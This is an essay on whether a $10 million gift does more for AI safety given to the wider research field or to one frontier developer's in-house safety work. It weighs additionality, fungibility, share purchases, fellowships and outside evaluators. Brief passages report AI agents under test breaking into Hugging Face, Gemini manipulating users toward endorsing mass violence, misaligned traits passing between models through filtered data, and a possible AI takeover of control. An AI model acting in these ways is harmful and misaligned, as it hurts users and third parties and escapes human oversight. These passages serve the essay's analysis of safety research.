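# Funding the AI safety field or one leading developer's safety work: how to compare them

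## The two options and what money can buy in each

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because the systems act against their makers' intentions. Much of this research is done at the companies that build the most capable systems, and the rest at nonprofits, universities, government institutes and small specialist firms. A funder who wants to reduce the risks can support that wider field or one company's safety work. Which option does more good depends mostly on whether the work would have been done anyway and on what happens to the results.

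Suppose the funder has $10 million. That is a very large sum for some recipients and hardly noticeable for others. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, runs a fund for global catastrophic risks. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants totalling just under $1.2 million, less than an eighth of the funder's money. The AI company Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion before costs when it listed its shares in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), about 9,000 times the funder's money.

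### A frontier developer and the field around it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. In-house safety work is the safety research that such a company's own staff do and the safeguards they build. Some work on alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers intend. Others test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, or build systems that block harmful requests and monitor what a model does. OpenAI runs its tests under rules it calls the Preparedness Framework. For GPT-5, OpenAI also had outside teams test for deception, hacking skill and the ability to plan laboratory work.

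The main advantage of in-house teams is access to frontier models and large amounts of compute (processing power). OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says developers are well placed for research that needs these, while independent teams are better placed to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that fit no company's plans. OpenAI has a stake in this question, though it was funding outsiders when it wrote the piece.

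The wider field includes nonprofit laboratories such as LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded and which is designing an AI system meant to be safe by construction. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models that other organisations have built. Governments have their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the institute has recruited over 100 technical staff. Both institutes test models by voluntary agreement with the developers, whereas Founders Pledge expected the EU's AI Office to gain binding powers over frontier AI in August 2026. Training programmes bring new people in, and some organisations do no research but keep the others in touch. Field-building is spending that enlarges or improves this field as a whole.

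### What the funder can buy

There are about ten ways to spend the money, five on each side.

| What the money buys | Who decides on the spending | What the funder receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **With a developer** | | |
| Unrestricted gift | The company's management and board | Goodwill, and no claim on the company |
| Gift restricted to safety | The company, within the purpose the agreement sets | Reports on the work |
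| Newly issued shares | The company's management and board | An asset it can resell, with any votes attached |
| Shares from another holder | The seller, who keeps the money | The same asset |
| Outside work on the developer's models | The outside team, within the access the developer allows | Findings, often after the developer's review |
| **In the field** | | |
| Training places | Programme staff, who pick the fellows, and mentors, who shape the topics | New researchers, free to work anywhere |
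| Research grants | The grantee, following an agreed plan | Papers, tools and progress reports |
| Seed money | The founders | A new organisation, and shares if it is a company |
| Compute | The researchers who use it | Experiments that were out of reach before |
| Share in a pooled fund | The fund's managers | Their choice of grants, and an account of it |

An unrestricted gift is the simplest way to give a developer money, but it is the hardest to trace because it joins the company's other income. The best-known precedent is the grant that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit. A gift to Anthropic today would go to a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests against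 a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. That duty does not require the company to spend a gift on safety research.

A restricted gift doesn't guarantee that a company will spend more on safety. The agreement can oblige the company to spend $10 million on safety, but a company that already planned to spend more than that can use the gift to pay researchers it employs anyway and move its own $10 million to something else. Money that can be switched this easily is called fungible. The funder may receive accurate reports on excellent research even though the gift, in effect, paid for something else, such as a small part of a data centre.

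Buying shares adds to a company's capital only when the shares are newly issued. Otherwise, the money goes to the previous owner. In Anthropic's offering, the company sold about 1.1 billion new shares, and existing stockholders sold 23.6 million of their own, from which Anthropic received nothing. Anyone who has bought the stock on the exchange since then has normally paid another holder.

At the offering price of $83, $10 million bought about 120,000 shares with one vote each. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, all such shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters, a single special share gives the co-founders the other 50.1%, and a separate trust elects most of the board. The votes therefore give a buyer very little influence. But a buyer can later sell the shares and give the proceeds to someone else, which a donor cannot do with a gift.

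Outside research on a developer's models is the hardest work to assign to either option, because the researchers are independent but usually need the developer's consent. They don't need it for models that anyone can download, and METR lists its studies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having had no company involvement. Philanthropic funders have a clear role here because METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. Developers provide access and free use of their models, but someone else has to pay the salaries.

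Consent comes with conditions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. OpenAI went further in November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through the terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.
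- METR sets its own priorities, but within one training run that the agreement specifies.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. To Mowshowitz this looks a lot like contract work.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

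OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, disputes that the agreements provide this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she points out that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the promise, which seems right. For a funder, this means that a developer can limit what an outside evaluation finds out, no matter who pays for it.

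Prices are easier to find for the field than for a single developer. Astra is a five-month training programme at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, California. Its listing, *Astra Fellowship*, offers each fellow $8,400 a month plus a research budget of about $15,000 a month. One place therefore costs about $117,000 before mentors, staff and rooms, so $10 million would pay for at most 85 places. Mentors have a large say in what the fellows study. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects offered by four other programmes and calls them "more like a bet than a menu".

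The funder cannot choose where the fellows go next. Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Their employers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as nonprofits and government institutes. Some field-building money therefore helps staff the developers' own teams.

A research grant pays a team to carry out a plan it has proposed. The largest of the Founders Pledge grants, $500,000, went to the nonprofit laboratory FAR.AI to test whether models manipulate people. Seed money goes to an organisation that is just starting. A 2025 notice, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, mentioned sums from $100,000 for the earliest stage up to $1–2 million. An investor who seeds a company gets shares, while a donor who seeds a nonprofit does not. Either way, the founders make nearly all the decisions.

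Researchers often get compute as credits for an API, the paid interface through which outsiders use a developer's models. A funder who buys these credits for an academic team is also a customer of the developer, though a very small one.

Donors who give to a pooled fund don't have to judge applicants, but they give up the choice of where their money goes. The fund's managers may pick projects that a donor looking for research would never have come across. For example, Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that coordinates some 130 organisations in AI policy and biosecurity. It also gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for opinion polls and press work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions.

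### Where developers fund the field

Several developers are also among the AI safety field's larger funders, which makes the two options harder to compare.

The Alignment Project is the best-documented case. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million for independent alignment research. In February 2026, OpenAI added $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) and other new partners joined, bringing the total to over £27 million. Roughly a fifth of the money came from one frontier developer. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as public bodies and philanthropies.

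OpenAI says it has no influence on which projects win, and the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer its grant. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, which came from 466 institutions. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. The winners include LawZero and a team led by economists at Yale and MIT that applies the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems.

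A funder cannot simply add $10 million to this fund. In February the UK government announced a second round, which UK AISI expected to open in the summer. AISI has since closed applications and now calls a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", though it expects to run further academic grant programmes.

In Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, gives one reason for a company to pay for research it does not direct. She says no organisation will solve the hardest problems alone, so the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions. The company may also do it for its reputation.

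The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is more closely tied to the company. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and gives external researchers a stipend, compute, OpenAI mentors and optional desks at Constellation. Fellows must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. They get API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems (OpenAI, 2026), and that access is what most distinguishes in-house work.

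The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. A company can pay outsiders to work on safety and cut its own safety teams within a few years of each other, so its outside funding is weak evidence of its internal priorities.

Anthropic runs a comparable programme, which gives each fellow about $15,000 of compute a month and mentoring from its own staff. In one project, fellows used a model that preferred owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too. Anthropic reports that misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when both models shared the same base model.

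The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, now runs the AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research on developers' products. The four companies and several philanthropic partners set up the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million in all. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, administered it at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

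The fund has paid out two rounds of grants, and its remaining money is for narrowly scoped projects on urgent problems, so it is not an obvious place for new money either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million in the second round, including FAR.AI, the California Institute of Technology and Apollo Research. Eleven months after that announcement, Apollo agreed to assess OpenAI, one of the fund's backers. Independence is therefore a matter of degree in a field this small, though the sums are modest and the connection doesn't prove bias.

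The most workable way to separate the two options is by who employs the researcher. Work by a developer's own staff is in-house safety work, while support for researchers elsewhere is field-building, even when a developer pays for it. Field-building therefore includes the Alignment Project, the fellowships and the AI Safety Fund. The exception is outside work on a developer's unreleased models, which belongs with the developer's safety work because it requires the developer's consent.

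### An estimate for comparing them

Most of these purchases pay, in the end, for people doing research. The common unit is therefore the research-year: one year of full-time safety research by one person. A simple estimate of what a gift achieves is

value = (M / c) × a × q × u × (1 − d) + i − h

where:

- M is the gift in dollars.
- c is the cost per research-year, including salary, compute, support and, where relevant, training.
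- a is additionality, the share of the gift that adds safety work which would not otherwise have happened.
- q is quality, the value of a research-year relative to a stated benchmark year, which counts as 1.
- u is adoption, the chance that somebody puts a result to use in the AI systems or rules where it matters.
- d is redirection, the expected share of the supported work that the recipient later cuts, delays or turns to commercial ends.
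- i is influence, the change in the recipient's or the industry's own decisions that the support brings about, beyond the work it pays for.
- h is harm, the costs the support itself causes, such as faster progress in AI capabilities or undeserved credibility for a company.

The value is measured in benchmark research-years that are both new and in use, and i and h must be in the same unit. Value divided by M is the gift's leverage, which is the safety benefit per dollar, including the gift's effect on other people's money and decisions.

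Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gift (M) is $10 million and a research-year costs $250,000 (c). The gift then buys 40 research-years. If half of them are additional (a = 0.5), 20 remain. Quality at the benchmark (q = 1) leaves that number unchanged. An even chance of adoption (u = 0.5) reduces it to 10, and losing a fifth to redirection (d = 0.2) reduces it to 8. Adding 3 for influence and subtracting 1 for harm makes the gift worth 10 benchmark research-years.

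The first part of the estimate is a product, so one very low factor makes the whole product low. If a developer would have done all the same safety work without the gift, a is zero, and only influence and harm remain. The gift can still be worth making, but only i can justify it. The same holds for shares bought from another holder, because no money reaches the company. Newly issued shares do bring the company money, but the funder gets an asset in return, so the fair comparison is with what the funder gives up, which may be much less than the purchase price.

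Some field-building is also hard to measure in research-years. An opinion poll in defence of a government institute, for example, adds no research-years, so its value has to be counted in i. A clearer example of adoption comes from FAR.AI, which, according to Founders Pledge, showed that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Few results have such a direct effect, and a funder who assumed this one was typical would set u far too high.

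The estimate is a way to organise judgements, since nobody can look up a, q or u. Errors in the inputs also multiply. If c is half its true value and a, q and u are each twice theirs, the result is sixteen times too high. A lead of two or three to one for either option is therefore not persuasive by itself.

The factors are also not independent. A developer is most willing to fund research it means to use, so the projects most likely to be adopted may be the ones that needed no outside money. In an extreme case, half the projects would have gone ahead without the gift, and the developer adopts all of them, while the other half exist only because of the gift, and nobody uses them. Then a and u are both 0.5, and multiplying them gives 0.25, even though none of the projects that exist because of the gift are used.

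## Estimating what would happen without the money

Additionality (a) compares what happens with the gift to what would happen without it, and the funder sees only one of these. The funder therefore has to guess how likely it is that someone else would have paid, and what that other payer does with the money it saves.

Let p be the chance that another payer would have covered the work, and let f be the share of the saved money that this payer then spends on other safety work. Then

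a = 1 − p × (1 − f)

If nobody else would have paid, p is 0 and a is 1. If somebody certainly would have, p is 1 and a equals f. A charity that funds only AI safety has an f close to 1, because when it no longer needs to make a grant, it can spend the money on the next safety project on its list. A company that also buys chips and pays a sales force has a much lower f.

### A restricted gift to a company with plenty of cash

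A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year, including $300 million on safety. A funder gives it $10 million for interpretability, which is research into how models work internally.

1. The money arrives, and the agreement obliges the company to spend it on interpretability.
2. The company already has an interpretability team. It charges $10 million of the team's salaries and compute to the gift.
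3. The $10 million of its own money that the company had set aside for the team is now free.
4. Management returns this money to the general budget and divides it like any other income. At the company's usual 3%, safety gets $300,000 and everything else gets $9.7 million.

The safety budget has gone from $300 million to $300.3 million, so a is 0.03, although the company has kept to the agreement.

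Real budgets adjust less freely than this. Economists who study grants from central to local governments have often found that more of the money stays with its intended purpose than the theory predicts, a pattern they call the flypaper effect. A research team with a new grant may well keep its old budget for a year, if only because nobody revises the plan. But management can take the gift into account when it draws up the next budget. The funder can require that the gift add to existing spending, but this helps only if the funder knows what the company would otherwise have spent, and a fast-growing company would probably have raised its safety budget anyway.

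Anthropic is an extreme case because it has so much cash. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts its cash at $112.4 billion on June 30, 2026, with another $19.3 billion in short-term investments. A $10 million gift would be less than 1/13,000 of that total. Only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The November listing then raised another $91.6 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) also reports plans to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

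Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. At that rate, $10 million would cover about five hours of that spending. If a safety project at Anthropic has no budget, a lack of cash is very unlikely to be the reason.

Anthropic has also committed nearly $900 billion to computing, however, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Understanding AI points out that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover these commitments, and that the company could struggle if demand for its products levels off. Managers might then cut safety teams, and outside money could keep some researchers in their jobs. But this is a reason to hold the money until that happens. A gift made now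 would add little to a very large reserve, and a company in trouble would have even more reason to move its own money elsewhere.

### What Anthropic's "for-profit value" implies

Anthropic has given a reason to set p high for its in-house work. In October 2026 it announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a new entity that will hold some of the company's shares and use them for the public good. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that safety and interpretability research has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit, so the company keeps it, along with applied biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, in the business rather than the fund.

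If safety research helps sell Claude, the company has a reason to pay for it without any donor, but it may pay for less than the public would want. Suppose a project costs $10 million, would earn the company $6 million by making its models more reliable, and would spare outsiders $50 million of harm. A company that looked only at profit would turn it down. A funder who offered the missing $4 million could make the whole $10 million project happen, which would be an unusually good use of a gift.

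Such projects are hard to find. An outsider cannot see which ones management has rejected, and managers who want the money have an incentive to describe a planned project as one they cannot justify. The company may also be willing to lose money on safety, in which case fewer projects need the top-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company's listing documents understate how much it would pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic would have funded some unprofitable projects anyway, and p is higher than the documents suggest.

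### When outside research replaces in-house work

A developer can also cut back its own safety work because someone outside has done it, even if the developer receives no funding. This may happen in two ways, according to an argument from September 2026.

One argument is based on commercial incentives. A developer spends on safety as long as this is profitable, because customers want dependable models and a serious accident is expensive. If a nonprofit publishes a monitoring tool that the developer was going to build, the developer uses the tool and builds less itself, so total safety effort stays about the same. On this view, funding work that a developer might produce within a couple of months is a poor use of a donor's money.

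The other works through warning signs, visible failures that alarm companies, governments and the public. An incident leads them to put more effort into safety, which makes incidents rarer, and their attention then moves elsewhere. Similarly, adding a second heater to a room with a thermostat mostly makes the furnace run less. Even if a funder pays for useful work that no developer had planned, the gain may fade because fewer incidents mean less pressure on everybody else.

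The argument's main example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the argument, OpenAI's safety effort had fallen behind its models' abilities, and the incident raised effort and concern again. OpenAI's promise in September to give outside evaluators access fits this account, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the promise, and a rise in effort after an accident does not show that effort would fall after a donation.

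Replacement also has to be nearly complete for the conclusion to hold in full. If a developer cuts 40 cents of its own work for every dollar of outside work, the outside dollar still adds 60 cents. If the developer would have produced the same tool nine months later, and the tool stays useful for three years, the outside team has still gained a quarter of the tool's useful life. Published research also reaches every developer, including smaller competitors that might never have built a tool Anthropic would have built anyway.

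The argument doesn't apply to some work, as its proponents accept. Developers have little commercial reason to fund methods for verifying an international AI treaty, or very ambitious alignment research that may take a decade to pay off. Neither does much to prevent the next incident, so neither weakens public alarm. The argument doesn't count against political advocacy either, and is in fact a reason to fund it. Technology companies may respond by lobbying more. Proponents reply that this would at least cost the companies money, and that advocates are right while the public distrusts the companies. That seems too confident, since well-funded lobbies often win.

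A company that cares about more than profit is another exception. It keeps spending on safety past the point where doing so adds to profit, and it may use the money that outside work saves it for something else of value. This raises f in the formula, but it is hard to judge by how much for Anthropic. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. If he is right, much of an extra dollar would go to making models more capable.

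The argument also stops applying once AI systems could take control away from people, because a failure may then leave nobody in a position to learn from it. From that point, developers' internal safeguards matter even if they prevent every visible incident. Nobody knows when that point will come, and it could be soon.

Before then, the argument implies that preventing incidents could do slight harm, because small incidents lead governments to act before a large one happens. This is the argument's weakest step, since incidents hurt people and governments may react badly or not at all. A funder can accept that outside work often replaces in-house work and still want to prevent incidents.

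### Shortages that cash does not cure

A developer with $130 billion can still be short of experienced safety researchers, because they are scarce. If a gift leads the company to hire five of them from nonprofits, its safety team grows by five and the rest of the field shrinks by five. The gift's additionality is then zero or close to it, even though the company's payroll has grown.

Compute can also be scarce. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that computing capacity it has contracted for may arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all if its suppliers lose their financing. When compute is scarce, safety experiments compete with customers and with the training of new models for the same chips. Management decides who gets them, and $10 million from a donor is unlikely to change that decision.

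The shortage of people means that funding for field-building makes more difference. A training programme that produces a capable researcher adds someone a rich company could not quickly have hired, even if that researcher later joins Anthropic. In that case, paying for training outside the developer may be the best way to enlarge its safety team.

### New and second-hand shares

*How Investors Can (and Can't) Create Social Value* (Paul Brest, Ronald Gilson and Mark Wolfson, 2018) argues that it is easy for investors to hold shares that match their values, but much harder to make a company create more social value by holding them. When socially minded buyers push up the price of a listed share, investors who care only about returns sell to them until the price falls back to what the company's prospects justify, so raising capital becomes no cheaper for the company.

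So second-hand shares do not help the company through their price either, and a stays at 0. $10 million is also far too little to move the share price of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

Buying newly issued shares adds nothing if another investor would have bought them, and Anthropic's offering is a clear example. Investors asked for several times the number of shares on offer, the company sold about 19% more than it first planned, and the price of $83 was above the expected range of $70 to $78. If a funder had not bought 120,000 of those shares, another investor would have paid the same price for them. That investor is very unlikely to have given the money to safety research instead. So p is about 1, and f and a are both about 0.

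In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (2025), Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp examine when responsible investors make a difference. In their model, a company chooses between a cleaner and a dirtier way of producing, and investors who care only about profit will supply any amount of capital at the market return. A responsible fund that simply buys the cleanest companies at market prices therefore changes nothing. To change a company's choice, the fund must accept a lower return in exchange for the cleaner option and judge each investment against what the company would have done without it.

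In Anthropic's case, the funder would have to offer capital on terms that other investors refuse and ask for more safety work in return. A start-up without revenue might take $10 million on such terms, but a company with an oversubscribed offering has no reason to.

### What Anthropic's first round added

Anthropic was once such a start-up. In May 2021 it raised $124 million in its first round, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The shares were new, and the company had no product to sell.

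Whether these investors made a difference depends on who would have replaced them. The founders had held senior positions at OpenAI, and WGCU notes that they quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Ordinary venture capitalists might well have supplied the first $124 million a few months later. But they might have insisted on a more conventional company, whereas several of the actual investors were already worried about AI risk. Any value of p between 0.5 and 0.9 seems defensible.

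Even if p were low, not all of the money would count as additional safety work, because it funded a whole company, which went on to build frontier models and compete with OpenAI. The safety research counts towards the first part of the estimate, and any acceleration of the race counts as harm (h). On this evidence, the round probably added some safety work, but nobody can say how much.

The investors' returns may matter more than the round itself. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to KSL, they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Tallinn, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, also fund AI safety. Much of these investors' money comes from other sources, so Anthropic shouldn't get credit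 for all of this giving.

To count such returns, the funder should include only the gain beyond what an ordinary investment would have earned, and only the part that goes to AI safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $10 million grows to $500 million, while an index fund would have turned it into $15 million. The extra gain is $485 million. If the investor gives half of it to safety, and 80% of those grants are additional, the investment has added $194 million of safety work, which very few gifts could match.

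But the calculation starts from an investment already known to have succeeded. If one such start-up in 20 does this well and the others fail, the expected value of the $10 million is $25 million. The extra gain is then $10 million, and the expected addition to safety work is $4 million.

A successful investor may also never give the money away. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022 and collapsed later that year. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the best-known donors to causes such as AI safety. In 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

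People who buy the shares today cannot expect the returns of those who bought in 2021. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion including options and similar securities, and about $1.1 trillion without them. A fiftyfold gain would require a value of at least $55 trillion. Buying the shares may be a good investment, but the funder should compare it with other investments rather than with gifts.

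### Who else funds the field

Work in the wider field might also be funded without a given donor's money, since other donors are looking for good projects too and there is far more money available than a year ago. The figures below date from August 2026 and cover only giving to AI safety. Many are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
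| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker backed mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds that Tallinn pays for | $35 million | $30 million |
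| Lightcone Commons | New fund with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | AISTOF, Manifund, BlueDot Impact and the Long-Term Future Fund | About $20 million | About $20 million |
| **Total** | | **About $0.55 billion** | **About $1.8 billion** |

The totals include some dollars twice. For example, Coefficient Giving has made grants to BlueDot Impact, and AISTOF gives through Manifund. The totals also leave out governments, smaller donors such as Founders Pledge, and what the developers spend on their own staff.

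The 2026 figures are much less certain than the 2025 ones. Longview's $350 million is a projection based on the second half of the year matching a strong first half. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes and had announced about $130 million in grants by August. The $250 million is a guess at how much of that $1 billion will go to what the foundation calls AI resilience. That programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so the amount for safety research in the sense used here could be much smaller.

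If these forecasts are roughly right, $10 million is about 0.6% of the field's philanthropic money in 2026, which is small but many times larger than the gift's share of Anthropic's cash. What another funder does with the money it saves matters more than the share. Suppose the funder supports a training programme that Coefficient Giving was about to support. Coefficient can then use its money for another grant. If that grant also goes to AI safety, the gift has still added safety work, though perhaps a slightly weaker project, which lowers quality (q) rather than additionality.

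Fungibility is therefore much less damaging here than inside a company, but some money can still leave the field. Coefficient gives to about a dozen causes. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, according to KSL. Some of what it saves on AI safety may go to malaria nets. Money can also sit unspent for a while if a funder has too few staff to assess new grants.

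Donors have reason to ask Coefficient about a project before giving, because it accounts for more than half of the expected total and its decision often determines whether the project needs another donor. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it might grow a lot but there was a great deal of room for other organisations. A smaller funder can look for projects that Coefficient declined because of policy or limited staff time rather than doubts about their merit.

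### Money that has not arrived yet

Anthropic's listing could change the field's finances within a year or two. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that about 20% of the company's shares will go to public purposes. That share includes the new fund, the co-founders' pledge to donate 80% of their equity and a programme in which the company matches its staff's gifts of shares. At the offering price, 20% of the company is worth $220–300 billion, depending on whether options count. That is more than 100 times the field's expected philanthropic funding for 2026.

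It would be a mistake to treat this as money for AI safety, or even as money that anybody can spend today.

| Commitment | Approximate value | How firm it is | When it becomes available | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public Benefit Fund, first 5% of shares | $55–75 billion | Subject to stockholder approval when announced | No timetable yet | The public good, with effects on jobs as the main example |
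| Public Benefit Fund, further 2% for each 50% rise in value | Depends on growth | At the board's discretion | After growth above an undisclosed baseline | As above |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion | A public pledge | As the founders sell or give shares | Causes the founders choose |
| Staff gifts and the company's match | $50–110 billion | Firm once a charity holds the shares | Mostly from spring 2027 | Causes the staff choose |
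| OpenAI Foundation's 2026 budget | $1 billion | A spending plan | About $130 million granted by August | Several causes, including AI resilience |

The amount for staff gifts is what remains of the 20% after the fund and the founders' pledge, so it is a rough inference.

The fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that Anthropic has not yet published detailed governance arrangements or eligibility rules. The fund may make large donations to nonprofits, some of which could work on AI safety. But the example Anthropic gives is the labour market, where it had already committed $200 million to research and other measures.

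The founders' plans are just as uncertain. They sold 23.6 million shares in the offering for nearly $2 billion, the only equity they are known to have turned into cash in the listing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one of them will soon donate to the Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. The pledge is firm evidence that the founders intend to give, but not that they'll give to safety research.

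Staff gifts are probably the most reliable source. About half of the company's employees take part in the matching programme. Many use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let a donor give shares now and choose the charities later. Donors cannot take the shares back, but they can wait years before passing the money on. KSL reports that many employees also cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The price may have fallen by then.

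Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.85 billion more each year, roughly double its expected total for 2026. But the $37 billion is intended giving, and past waves of technology wealth have often led to more promises than grants. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

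The prospect of this money makes speed more valuable to a funder with $10 million today. If a project would find another donor in mid-2027, a gift now funds it less than a year earlier, though that may still matter a great deal if AI is advancing quickly. Other work will probably remain short of money. Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and employees whose wealth is in AI shares may hesitate to finance campaigns for limits on AI companies.

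### Setting a for a particular gift

To set a for a gift to a developer, the funder can proceed as follows:

1. Ask the company what it will do if the gift does not come, and ask for a budget or a dated decision as evidence. A project that management has already rejected in writing deserves a low p.
2. Set f at the share of an extra dollar that the company would spend on safety. If the company discloses its safety spending, the current share is a reasonable start.
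3. Find out who will do the work. If the researchers would come from other safety projects, a is close to 0 whatever the agreement promises.
4. For shares, check whether the company issued them and whether other buyers were waiting. If they were second-hand, or if the offering was oversubscribed, set a to 0 and treat the purchase as an investment.

In the field, the steps differ because several payers may be interested:

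1. List everyone who might pay for the project, including developers that could do the same work themselves. Ask the applicants where else they have applied, and ask the largest funders directly.
2. Give each likely payer its own p and f. With two possible payers, of whom at most one would have stepped in, the formula becomes a = 1 − p₁(1 − f₁) − p₂(1 − f₂).
3. Reduce p if the other money would have come late. A nine-month delay to work that stays useful for three years takes a quarter off p.
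4. Check the guess later by following up applicants the funder turned down. If most of them found money elsewhere, p is high.

The last step, checking whether rejected projects found other money, takes little effort, and funders could learn a great deal from it. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project alone had more than 700 unsuccessful applications. Rejected projects tend to be weaker than accepted ones, so the share that find other money gives a low estimate of p for the projects a funder does support.

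These are plausible starting values for late 2026.

| Purchase | p | f | a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gift to Anthropic restricted to safety | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Anthropic shares, from the offering or the exchange | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grant for research that developers also want | 0.3 for other funders, 0.5 for developers | 0.7 for other funders, 0.03 for developers | 0.43 |
| Training place or general research grant | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
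| Treaty verification or political advocacy | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.91 |

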